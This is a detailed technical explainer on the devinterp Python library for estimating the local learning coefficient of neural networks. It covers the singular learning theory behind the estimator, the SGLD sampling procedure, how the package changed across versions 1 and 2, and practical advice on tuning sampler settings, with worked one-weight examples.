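# The devinterp library: estimating the local learning coefficient of neural networks in practice

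## What the local learning coefficient is and how it is estimated

devinterp is an open-source Python package for measuring how complex a trained neural network is near its current weights. Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit, first released it in 2023. A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes those weights to lower the loss, a score of how badly the outputs fit the data. The package estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises. The LLC comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, neural networks among them, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

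The package takes its name from developmental interpretability, a research agenda that studies a network's internal structure through how it forms during training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the agenda's central claim as the idea that properties that are hard to analyse in a finished network may leave measurable signatures while the network is learning. The loss alone is a weak signature, because very different networks can reach the same loss. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, the post that introduced the library to alignment researchers, wanted a complexity measure mainly to detect phase transitions, moments when a network abruptly changes what it is computing. They thought most of the safety risk lay in sudden, unwanted changes to a model's values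 or capabilities, and they expected such transitions to be common but hidden in larger models. Barez and colleagues still class the agenda as long-term work, aimed more at explaining how capabilities develop than at predicting or controlling them.

### Complexity as shrinking volume

Take trained weights $w^*$ at the bottom of a valley in the loss, and ask how many nearby settings do almost as well. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance $t$. As $t$ goes to zero, the volume shrinks according to a law that Watanabe discovered and that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted to the neighbourhood of a single solution:

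$$V(t) \approx c\, t^{\lambda} (-\log t)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, which only affects a slowly varying logarithmic factor. A low $\lambda$ means that many good settings remain even at a strict tolerance, so it takes little precision to specify one. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes $\lambda$ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

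For example, if a network has one weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the loss stays below $t$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{t}$ and $\sqrt{t}$. This interval has length $2t^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2t^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Reducing $t$ by a factor of 10,000 shortens the interval 100-fold for $w^2$ but only 10-fold for $w^4$.

Simpler measures of complexity don't give the correct value for $w^4$, which is 1/4. Classical statistics assigns 1/2 to each parameter. This is correct when the loss curves upward like a parabola in every direction, but it gives 1/2 for $w^4$ as well as for $w^2$. Counting only the directions with a non-zero second derivative gives 0, because the second derivative of $w^4$ at zero is zero and so the weight isn't counted.

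With more than one weight, $\lambda$ can also be less than half the parameter count. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example $(u+v)^2$, which has two parameters but $\lambda = 1/2$, because raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the function unchanged. Lau and colleagues use $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which has $\lambda = 1/4$ even though every second derivative is zero at the origin. In general, half the parameter count is an upper bound on $\lambda$, and curvature gives only a lower bound.

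This matters in practice because real networks have many flat directions. According to Hoogland and van Wingerden, most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are often zero. A paraboloid fitted to such a valley has infinite volume. The usual fix adds a small constant to the zero eigenvalues, which makes the volume finite but still ignores the higher-order terms that determine the valley's true volume. Rescaling the weights can also change the Hessian, and therefore the measured flatness, even when the network's function stays the same. Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss.

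"Complexity" here means complexity for a particular model, a narrower sense than the everyday one. To show this, Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model that outputs $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The identity function has $\lambda = 1/2$ and the lookup table has $\lambda = 1/16$, so the lookup table counts as simpler by this measure. They suspect that the results are less counterintuitive for real networks, whose weights act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but they have no proof.

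### The free energy formula

Volume scaling connects to learning through Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all weights, the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. How much probability a region of weights receives depends on its free energy $F_n$, which is minus the logarithm of $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ integrated over the region against the prior. Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_n$ is the average loss on them. Lower free energy means more probability. Watanabe's free energy formula says that for large $n$

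$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

with smaller terms left out. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, contrasts this with the older Bayesian information criterion, which has $d/2$ in place of $\lambda$ for a model with $d$ parameters and fails for neural networks.

The formula balances accuracy against simplicity, and the balance depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 10$, and another has a loss of 0.09 and $\lambda = 50$. The second solution's better fit gives it an advantage of $0.01n$, while its extra complexity gives it a disadvantage of $40 \log n$. The posterior therefore favors the simpler solution until $n$ reaches about 43,000 and then moves to the more accurate one, which is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense.

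In practice, large networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Bayesian inference. SGD repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights to reduce the loss. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on SLT and alignment, acknowledges that most results in the theory concern the posterior and that SGD need not find the posterior's most probable weights. The LLC is a well-defined property of the loss in either case, but its role in determining what a network learns has been proved only for Bayesian learning.

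### From the formula to an estimator

The free energy formula lets us estimate $\lambda$ by subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ from $F_n$ and dividing by $\log n$. But nobody can compute $F_n$, because it is an integral over a small ball in a space with perhaps millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues avoid computing it by making two substitutions.

They begin by replacing the hard edge of the ball with a soft pull towards the trained weights. The result is the local posterior, a probability distribution that favours weights with low loss that are also close to $w^*$:

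$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^* \rVert^2\right\}$$

A larger inverse temperature $n\beta$ concentrates the distribution more on parameters with low loss, and a larger localization strength $\gamma$ concentrates it more tightly around $w^*$.

The next step uses an argument of Watanabe's to replace the free energy with an average that a sampler can estimate. We compute the free energy with $\beta L_n$ in place of $L_n$ and let $\beta$ run from 0 to 1. The free energy is zero at $\beta = 0$, where the data have no influence, and reaches the value we want at $\beta = 1$. Its slope at each $\beta$ is the average of $nL_n$ over the posterior at that $\beta$. By the mean value theorem, the slope at some intermediate $\beta$ equals the full rise from 0 to 1, so the posterior average at that $\beta$ equals the free energy we want. Watanabe proves that there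 is exactly one such $\beta$ and that it approaches $1/\log n$ as the number of data points $n$ grows.

Setting $\beta = 1/\log n$, putting the average in place of $F_n$ and rearranging gives the estimator:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*) \right)$$

The estimate $\hat\lambda$ is $n\beta$ times the difference between the average loss of weights drawn from the local posterior and the loss at the trained weights. If moving the weights around barely raises the loss, the estimate is low.

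The volume law shows more directly why this works. If $V(t)$ grows like $t^\lambda$, then the amount of weight space with excess loss near $t$ scales like $t^{\lambda-1}$. The posterior multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta t}$, so $t$ has a density proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta t}$, whose mean is exactly $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying this mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

The same calculation suggests that $1/\log n$ is not the only valid choice. Chen and Murfet (2025) note in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that Watanabe's theorem also covers constant multiples of it, and that researchers often choose other values because the sampler behaves better. The theorem also implies that convergence is slow, because random fluctuation in the ideal estimate shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. With a true $\lambda$ of 100 and a million examples, the standard deviation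 from this fluctuation could be nearly 2, even when the model can represent the data exactly.

### A worked example

Set $n\beta = 30$, which is what the $1/\log n$ rule gives for about 150 examples, and turn localization off ($\gamma = 0$).

For the loss $w^2$, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-30w^2}$. This is a bell curve centered at zero with variance 1/60, so the average of $w^2$ is 1/60. The loss at the trained weight, $w = 0$, is zero, so the estimate is $30 \times 1/60 = 1/2$.

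For the loss $w^4$, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-30w^4}$, which is flatter in the middle than a Gaussian and drops off more sharply. The average of $w^4$ under this posterior is $1/(4 \times 30) = 1/120$, by integration by parts, so the estimate is $30 \times 1/120 = 1/4$.

Both answers are exact at any $n\beta$ because each loss is a pure power of $w$. The weight is typically about 0.25 from zero in the $w^4$ valley, compared with 0.13 in the $w^2$ valley, so it moves almost twice as far with half the excess loss. Real losses mix many powers, so their estimates approach $\lambda$ only in the limit of large $n\beta$.

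### Drawing the samples

These averages came from integrals. A network needs a sampler, and the standard choice is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It starts from a continuous random motion, Langevin diffusion, whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, lay out the derivation: cut the motion into discrete steps, then replace the gradient over the whole dataset with a gradient over a small random batch. For the local posterior, each step changes the weights by

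$$\Delta w_t = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[-n\beta \nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma (w^* - w_t)\right] + \eta_t$$

The parts of the update are:

- $\epsilon$ is the step size, which sets how far the sampler moves per step.
- $-n\beta \nabla L_m(w_t)$ pushes towards lower loss. $L_m$ is the average loss on a batch of $m$ examples, and $\nabla L_m$ is its gradient, the direction of steepest increase.
- $\gamma(w^* - w_t)$ pulls back towards the trained weights, harder the further away the sampler is.
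- $\eta_t$ is random noise, drawn afresh for every weight from a bell curve with mean zero and variance $\epsilon$.

Without the noise this would be ordinary gradient descent with a leash. In fact the noise dominates any single step. Take the loss $w^2$ again, with $n\beta = 30$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and the weight at 0.1. The gradient term moves the weight by 0.003 towards zero, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The pull only shows up over many steps. (Run for long enough, this chain would return 0.508 instead of 0.5, because the steps are not infinitely small.)

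Each run of the sampler, called a chain, starts at $w^*$. At each step, the sampler records the batch loss and then updates the weights. The user discards the early steps, called burn-in, because the chain has not yet spread out from its starting point. The user then averages the remaining losses, subtracts the loss at $w^*$ and multiplies by $n\beta$. Lau and colleagues reuse the batch losses that the gradient computation already produces, so each step takes roughly as much computation as a step of ordinary training, which makes the method practical for large networks.

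### Assumptions that real networks break

The definition requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum of the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution. Trained weights are rarely at such a minimum, and weights saved halfway through training, which matter most for developmental interpretability, are even less likely to be. If lower loss lies nearby, the sampler can drift into it, and the average sampled loss can fall below the starting loss. The estimate is then negative, which is meaningless for a volume exponent. Chen and Murfet offer a partial explanation of why estimates are often sensible anyway. They break the data distribution into patterns of decreasing size and show, under some assumptions, that the estimate is insensitive to patterns below a threshold. The weights may then be close to a minimum for a coarser version of the data, and the inverse temperature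 determines how coarse that version is.

Users also have to measure the loss on the training data, since the population loss is unknown. They therefore use the same examples to find $w^*$ and to evaluate it, which makes $L_n(w^*)$ too low and pushes the estimate up. Watanabe warns against substituting the fitted minimum for the true one in singular models, where the gap between them can be much larger than in classical models. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this problem but saw no harm from it in their experiments on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities and have known exact values.

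Watanabe's proofs assume that the model's log-probabilities are analytic functions of the weights, meaning that a power series describes them locally. The ReLU activation violates this assumption because it has a kink at zero. The proofs also require relatively finite variance, a technical condition that holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

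The estimator also departs from the theory by using a soft Gaussian pull to keep the weights near $w^*$, instead of confining them to a bounded region. Lau and colleagues conjecture that it still targets the true LLC for suitable $\gamma$, but they have not proved this or worked out which values are suitable. The difference could matter a lot in large models. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that sampling with standard localization moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, which suggests that the sampling was not local.

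Finally, SGLD is not guaranteed to sample from the right distribution. Existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that even deep linear networks exceed the usual limits when they have two or more layers. They find that SGLD still recovers useful local information, and describe explaining this success as an open theoretical problem.

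## What the devinterp package contains and how it has changed

The proofs don't cover real networks, so only experiments could show whether the estimator works on them. In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus wrote that its main uncertainties when it started in October 2023 included whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities in networks of a useful size, and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. The devinterp package gave other researchers the code to investigate these questions.

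By the time of that report, researchers had accurate estimates for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, and Timaeus hoped to analyse GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, by the end of the year. In early 2025 Timaeus reported that it had scaled the method to models with billions of parameters, and it considered its main worries about tractability settled. It had feared that larger models would need far more samples, but a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements. However, nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so chains that give consistent estimates could all be wrong in the same way.

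### The teaching material

Alignment researchers usually came to the package through *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, which explains the LLC, sketches the estimator and ends with the two lines of code that install the package and import its main function. The article jokingly describes the process as easy up to that point. It calls the package "a research tool, not a plug-and-play observable printing press", and tells readers to expect tedious tuning and estimates that are negative, infinite or strangely high.

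*Learning coefficient estimation* is a guide for a smaller group of people who want to improve the estimator itself. It starts from an idealised case in which the loss on infinite data is known and works towards the noisy case found in practice. According to the guide, readers who only want an estimate for their own project can use the library without knowing all the details.

That advice is hard to reconcile with the package's own description. *DevInterp* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), the page for the last release of version 1, warns that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science" and takes time and pain to get working. Most of the pain comes from the sampler, but the guide leaves sampling to general tutorials on the grounds that it isn't specific to SLT. A user who skips the details therefore has little help when a chain goes wrong, apart from a calibration notebook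 and, more recently, a guide to the sampler's settings.

Timaeus's learning page, *Learn about SLT*, groups its material by the reader's background. Mathematicians and physicists get introductory essays, pen-and-paper exercises and Watanabe's two textbooks, with a warning that the first is not easy to read. Machine learning engineers start with the papers on LLC estimation, then move to the example notebooks, which Timaeus recommends working through before starting a new project. A separate path is for people who first want to know why SLT matters for alignment.

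One of the notebooks covers grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. *Here's a quick interesting-seeming devinterp result*, a short post built on this notebook, shows that the estimated LLC tracks performance on unseen data during training. The notebook includes the code for choosing the sampler's settings, so a newcomer can try to reproduce a known result before measuring anything new.

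Users can ask questions on a Discord server. Timaeus, a remote-first organisation, said at its founding that it did much of its collaboration there and in online seminars, so a beginner with a failing sampling chain could get help from the people who developed the method.

### Version 1: a sampler with callbacks

The first release of *DevInterp* offered little more than a function called `estimate_learning_coeff`, which took a trained model and some data and returned an estimate of the learning coefficient. A second function also returned the estimate from each chain and the spread. The example on the package's page imports only one of these functions but calls both, so it fails as printed.

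Later releases of version 1 split the job into parts. The user supplies a model written in PyTorch, a standard Python framework for neural networks, and a data loader, which serves the dataset in batches. The user also picks a sampler, such as SGLD, and one or more callbacks, which are pieces of code that run during sampling and record something. The LLC callback, `LLCEstimator`, collects the losses and computes the estimate from them at the end.

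Researchers who wanted a different measurement could write their own callback. For example, bfpill (2025), an outside user, wrote one to collect the loss on each input separately. But users have to decide what to record before the run starts. If no callback recorded a quantity, they have to sample again to get it.

Safety, a company that scans Python packages for vulnerabilities, reproduces the release notes from 1.0 onwards in its listing *Devinterp*. Version 1.0 mattered most to people working on language models, because earlier releases did not work directly with transformers, the architecture behind nearly all such models. On the documentation's home page, *DevInterp*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Wang (2024) advised users to wrap the model in a small class that unpacked the data first. In 1.0, users could instead write an evaluation function that prepares each batch and computes the loss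 as the model requires. The same release added a first version of refined LLCs, which measure only part of a network, and gradient accumulation, which processes a large batch in pieces so that it fits in memory. The home page still described the old workaround after 1.0, so newcomers who started there learned a step they no longer needed.

Version 1.1 replaced the temperature setting with nβ. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as raising nβ. Since nβ itself appears in the estimator and in the SGLD update, the change let users copy a value directly from a paper into the code.

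Version 1.3 merged the package's two samplers, SGLD and a related method with momentum and self-adjusting friction, into a single general one. It also added preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size. For example, if the loss is $100u^2 + 0.01v^2$ and there is no localization, a single step size for both weights has to be small enough to keep $u$ stable, and $v$ then needs at least 5,000 steps to lose its dependence on its starting value. A chain of a few hundred steps would hardly explore $v$. RMSProp, a preconditioning method borrowed from ordinary training, divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, so weights in flat directions move further.

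Timaeus said this kind of sampling gives better results and is less sensitive to the settings, and Hitchcock and Hoogland later favoured it in their benchmark on deep linear networks. Version 1.3 also corrected how the package assigns random seeds to chains, so a given seed no longer produces the same numbers as before. Reproducing an earlier result exactly requires the earlier release.

### Version 2: sample once, analyse later

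Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *DevInterp*, rebuilt the package around language models and stored data. In version 2.0 a single call to `llc()` runs the chains, averages the losses and applies the estimator. Their introductory example uses these arguments:

| Argument | What it sets | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | the trained network | a language model |
| `dataset` | the tokenized text that drives the sampler | training data |
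| `observables` | the datasets on which to record losses | the same training data |
| `lr` | step size, ε | 0.001 |
| `n_beta` | inverse temperature, nβ | 30 |
| `num_chains` | number of chains | 4 |
| `num_draws` | draws per chain | 200 |

The call returns the average LLC, a separate estimate for each chain, and the loss trace. The trace covers every step, including burn-in and any steps between draws. With 200 draws per chain, five steps per draw and 100 burn-in steps, each chain takes 200 × 5 + 100 = 1,100 steps, and the four chains take 4,400 in total. The example does not set the localization strength γ, so anyone who copies it uses the package's default, even though theory does not determine what the value should be.

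`llc()` calls `sample()`, which runs the chains and saves the results to disk. Other functions then compute the LLC and further measurements from the saved file. Sampling is the computationally intensive step, so a researcher who thinks of a new question can often answer it without sampling again. Observables also help, because the package can record losses on other data, such as a separate collection of computer code, while the sampler follows the training data.

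The saved file holds a separate loss for each token (a word or word fragment) that the language model predicts. A sequence of 1,024 tokens gives 1,023 losses, because the first token has no earlier text to predict it from. Keeping every loss lets a researcher check later which tokens contributed most to a result, but the files grow quickly. With 4 chains, 200 draws per chain and 100 such sequences per draw, the file holds about 82 million losses, or roughly 330 megabytes at four bytes each.

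Version 2 also makes weight restriction easier. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Their weights usually sit inside larger matrices whose layout differs between models. Users can now write `l0h1` to select head 1 in layer 0, or `embed` to select the weights that turn tokens into vectors, and the package finds the right entries. It supports more than 85 model types from Hugging Face, a widely used library and repository of open models. Passing the restriction to the sampler gives the refined LLC of that component.

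### Susceptibilities

The first of version 2's two new measurements describes how a component of the network responds to a change in the data. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a small shift in the data distribution, for example from general text towards legal documents or GitHub code, and ask how much it changes the posterior average of a quantity $\phi(w)$ tied to one component. In effect, $\phi$ is how far the loss rises when only that component's weights move.

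Let $h$ be the fraction of new data in the mixture, and let $\Delta L(w)$ be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The mixed loss is then $L + h\Delta L$. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ changes as $h$ increases from zero, divided by nβ:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\mathbb{E}_h[\phi(w)]\right|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi(w), \Delta L(w)\right]$$

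The second equality lets researchers estimate the response from samples drawn on the original data, without sampling on the shifted mixture. It holds because the posterior depends on $h$ only through the factor $e^{-n\beta h \Delta L}$, so differentiating an average under the posterior with respect to $h$ gives $-n\beta$ times a covariance.

The two sides agree, for example, for the one-weight loss $w^2$ with $n\beta = 30$. If the loss on the new data is $2w^2$, then $\Delta L = w^2$, and we can also use $w^2$ as $\phi$. The average of $w^2$ is $1/(60(1+h))$, whose derivative at $h = 0$ is $-1/60$. Dividing by $n\beta$ gives $\chi = -1/1800$. The covariance formula gives the same value because the variance of $w^2$ under the original posterior is $1/1800$. The sign is negative because the new data constrain the weight more tightly.

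Since the loss is an average over tokens, the covariance is a sum of contributions from each token, which can be positive or negative. Baker and colleagues arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix indexed by component and data shift, then look for the few patterns that account for most of the matrix. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, these patterns separated induction heads from multigram heads. Induction heads continue a sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text, while multigram heads handle common short sequences of tokens.

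The model in that experiment was tiny, and the method takes more compute as the number of components grows. Each weight restriction needs its own sampling run, so covering every head in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads takes 144 runs.

### Bayesian influence functions

The other new measurement connects one piece of data to another. An influence function estimates how a model's loss on example $j$ would change if training example $i$ counted for slightly more. The classical version requires inverting the Hessian, which zero eigenvalues make impossible. The Bayesian version uses the local posterior instead. If $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$, and we add $\delta\,\ell_i(w)$ to the total training loss, then

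$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \delta}\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell_j(w)]\right|_{\delta=0} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[\ell_i(w), \ell_j(w)\right]$$

If two examples have a positive covariance, their losses tend to rise and fall together as the sampler moves. Giving more weight to one should then lower the loss on the other. By default the package reports correlations, which divide each covariance by the two standard deviations, so that examples whose losses vary widely don't dominate the results. The user can compare individual tokens or whole sequences.

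One use is to predict how a model would behave if its developers retrained it without certain data, which takes far less compute than retraining it. A single sampling run covers every pair of examples. But weak influences are hard to detect. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from 800 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.035. Successive draws from a chain are not independent, so the actual error is larger.

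### What the redesign costs

Version 2 assumes a language model that predicts the next token and a dataset of tokenized sequences of equal length. Users can supply a different loss function, but it must still return one loss per token. For setups that differ more from language modeling, they have to call a lower-level function that runs one chain at a time. These setups include deep linear networks and other toy models, on which a newcomer can most easily check an estimate against the exact value.

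Code written for version 1 also needs changes. Snell and colleagues replaced the old estimation functions and callbacks, swapped data loaders for Hugging Face datasets and changed the format of the results. They provide a short migration guide, and users can still install the old release. The new design is better for someone studying a language model because it takes less code, keeps more data and offers measurements that version 1 lacked, but a student with a small image classifier may be better off with version 1.3.

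Snell and colleagues describe the package as a port of work that Timaeus developed mostly in-house. This porting began before version 2, as version 1.2, which Snyk's *devinterp* dates to 20 September 2024, also brought over changes from an internal code repository. Outsiders benefit from code that researchers have used in their own experiments, but they can get it late. For example, Timaeus announced in early 2025 that it was developing susceptibilities, but the public package didn't include them until 2026.

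### Timaeus, Resolution and the package's future

The main contributors to version 1 were Stan van Wingerden, Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and William Zhou. Version 2 lists ten authors, including all four, with William Snell first. Timaeus's leaders have since taken on a much larger project. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in mid-June that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had formed a nonprofit called Sequent to work on the safety of superintelligent AI. Its founders renamed it Resolution two weeks after the launch. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a formal verification startup was already called Sequent. The new name refers partly to resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that Watanabe's proofs rely on.

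Hoogland and van Wingerden are on Resolution's founding team, along with Marco Cozzi and Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, whereas Timaeus had eight staff and about 2.5 million dollars for 2025. In July 2026 the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving committed 108 million dollars to Resolution, plus another 52 million if Resolution meets conditions on hiring and computing needs. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, a small part of the money will go to other groups' research and to shared infrastructure that Resolution depends on.

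SLT is one of several research areas that Resolution hopes to cover, and neither its launch post nor its grant announcement mentions devinterp. The code remains in Timaeus's GitHub account, and the latest known release is 2.0.0. Neither organisation has publicly named a current maintainer.

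## How to choose the sampler's settings

Each user has to choose the sampler's settings, because good values depend on the network. The page for version 2.0 of *DevInterp* warns that all sampling is sensitive to these settings and links to a Sampling Hyperparameter Guide. The page for version 1.2 referred users to a Calibration notebook for choosing settings and a Diagnostics notebook for more advanced use. Lau and colleagues also give advice in an appendix, based largely on deep linear networks, where they could compare each estimate with the true value.

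Users usually run short chains over a grid of step sizes and inverse temperatures and look for a region where the estimate barely changes. They then lengthen the chains until the loss trace is flat, check that separate chains give similar estimates, and keep the same settings for every checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) in the study.

### Errors on a loss with a known answer

The one-weight loss $w^2$ with $n\beta = 30$ shows what each bad setting does, because its true LLC is 0.5. With full gradients and the trained weight at zero, the SGLD update, whose noise $\eta_t$ has variance $\epsilon$, simplifies to

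$$w_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon a}{2}\right) w_t + \eta_t, \qquad a = 2n\beta + \gamma$$

Once the chain settles, the variance $v$ of the weight stays the same from one step to the next, so $v = (1 - \epsilon a/2)^2 v + \epsilon$. Solving for $v$ gives the average loss, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the estimate:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta}{a(1 - \epsilon a/4)}$$

With exact sampling (the limit of tiny steps), only the localization error remains. The estimate is 0.492 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.25 at $\gamma = 60$, where the pull towards the trained weight is as strong as the pull of the loss. How small $\gamma$ must be depends on how steep the loss is. For the flatter loss $0.01w^2$, whose true LLC is also 0.5, $\gamma = 1$ gives 0.19. Real networks have many flat directions, so a $\gamma$ that barely affects the estimate in a steep direction can remove most of the contribution from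 the flat ones.

Large steps instead raise the estimate. With $\gamma = 0$, the estimate is about 0.508 at $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 0.588 at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Above $\epsilon = 4/60$, or about 0.067, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before, and the chain diverges.

### Sweeping step size and inverse temperature

Theory suggests starting from $n\beta = n/\log n$, and the function `default_nbeta` in version 1.2 of the package supplies a value from the data loader. A higher $n\beta$ brings the estimate closer to the limit in which the theory holds and makes a given $\gamma$ matter less, but it also makes the sampler less stable. For the loss $w^2$ without localization, the largest stable step is $2/(n\beta)$, so raising $n\beta$ from 30 to 300 lowers the limit from 0.067 to 0.0067. Users therefore need to sweep $n\beta$ and the step size together.

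Version 1 has a tool for choosing the sampler's settings, called `EpsilonBetaAnalyzer`. According to Timaeus' documentation page *devinterp package*, the tool's default is to try eight step sizes between 0.000001 and 0.01 with each of eight inverse temperatures and plot the 64 resulting estimates as a surface. If the user knows the true LLC, the tool can add it to the plot as a flat plane.

For $w^2$, we can calculate the result of a sweep directly. The table shows the average estimate at $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 0$ from chains with 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 recorded draws.

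| Step size ε | Average estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.03 | the chain has hardly left its starting point |
| 0.00001 | 0.22 | the chain is still spreading out |
| 0.0001 | 0.497 | close to the true value |
| 0.001 | 0.508 | close to the true value |
| 0.01 | 0.588 | large steps inflate the estimate |
| 0.1 | none | the chain diverges |

Raising the step size tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, changes the estimate by only about 2%. The user is looking for a plateau like this. If the sweep shows a steady slope instead, the chains are probably too short, and longer ones will extend the plateau towards smaller steps.

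A plateau shows that the step size is not distorting the answer much, but it doesn't rule out other errors. At $\gamma = 60$ the same sweep has an equally clear plateau, at about 0.25.

The sweep is also noisy because, by default, `EpsilonBetaAnalyzer` averages only the last 50 steps of each chain. For $w^2$ at $\epsilon = 0.001$, successive draws are so similar that 50 of them carry about as much information as two independent ones. A real network's estimate is less noisy because it averages over many weights, but it's still worth rerunning the chosen settings with longer chains.

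*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrows the choice of settings before estimating an unknown LLC. It first estimates the LLC of a deep linear network, where the true value is known, and keeps settings that come close to it. This catches a bad $\gamma$, which checking for a plateau alone can't do. However, the settings may not transfer to a network with a different loss landscape.

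### Burn-in, chain length and the acceptance rate

A healthy loss trace rises at first, as the chain spreads out from its low-loss starting point, and then levels off. Lau and colleagues recommend adding steps until the loss stops rising and discarding all the steps before that point. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. In their deep linear network experiments, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

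Smaller steps need a longer burn-in. For $w^2$, the average loss reaches 99% of its final value after about 76 steps at $\epsilon = 0.001$ and about 770 steps at $\epsilon = 0.0001$. Averaging over the first 100 steps at the smaller step size would give an estimate of about 0.12 instead of 0.5.

Lau and colleagues consider step size the most important setting and strongly recommend checking it with an acceptance rate. This rate comes from an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which compares the probability of each proposed step with that of the reverse step and rejects some steps to cancel the error from taking finite steps. This correction is usually ineffective or slow with small batches, so Lau and colleagues calculate the acceptance probability on a fraction of steps, such as one in twenty, without rejecting any.

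They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower rate means the steps are too large, so the user should reduce $\epsilon$. A higher rate means there may be room to increase it and save computation. (Their appendix prints these two corrections the wrong way round, which contradicts its own explanation of what a low rate means.)

The same acceptance rate can correspond to very different errors in the LLC. For $w^2$ at $\epsilon = 0.01$, the rate is about 0.96 even though the estimate is 18% too high. With 100 such independent weights, the percentage error is the same but the rate drops to about 0.73, because the errors from all the weights count towards a single acceptance probability. The check is therefore stricter for larger networks, and it can't replace the sweep.

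### Comparing chains

Several chains with the same settings should give similar estimates. If the estimates differ, the chains may be too short, or some may have moved to a different part of the loss landscape.

Agreement between chains is weaker evidence than it seems, because every chain starts from the same trained weights. Suppose a network has 10,000 independent weights, each with loss $w^2$, so its true LLC is 5,000. At $\epsilon = 0.000001$, with the chain lengths in the table, every chain would give an estimate of about 290. The chains would agree to within a few percent because none of them would have moved far from the starting weights.

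Averaging over chains is fine for the LLC but can cause problems for covariance-based measurements, such as influence functions. Averaging the loss traces across chains before computing covariances weakens the signal, according to a comment on the post *interpreting complexity*.

### How chains fail

**The chain diverges.** The loss grows until the program returns "not a number". For $w^2$ at $\epsilon = 0.1$, each step doubles the weight's distance from zero, so the loss grows about a millionfold every ten steps. A smaller step size with a longer chain fixes this.

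**The estimate is negative.** This happens when the sampler's average loss is lower than its starting loss. Suppose the loss is $w^2$ and training stopped at $w = 0.3$ instead of at the minimum. The starting loss is 0.09, but the sampler settles around zero, where the average loss is 1/60, so the estimate is $30 \times (1/60 - 0.09) = -2.2$.

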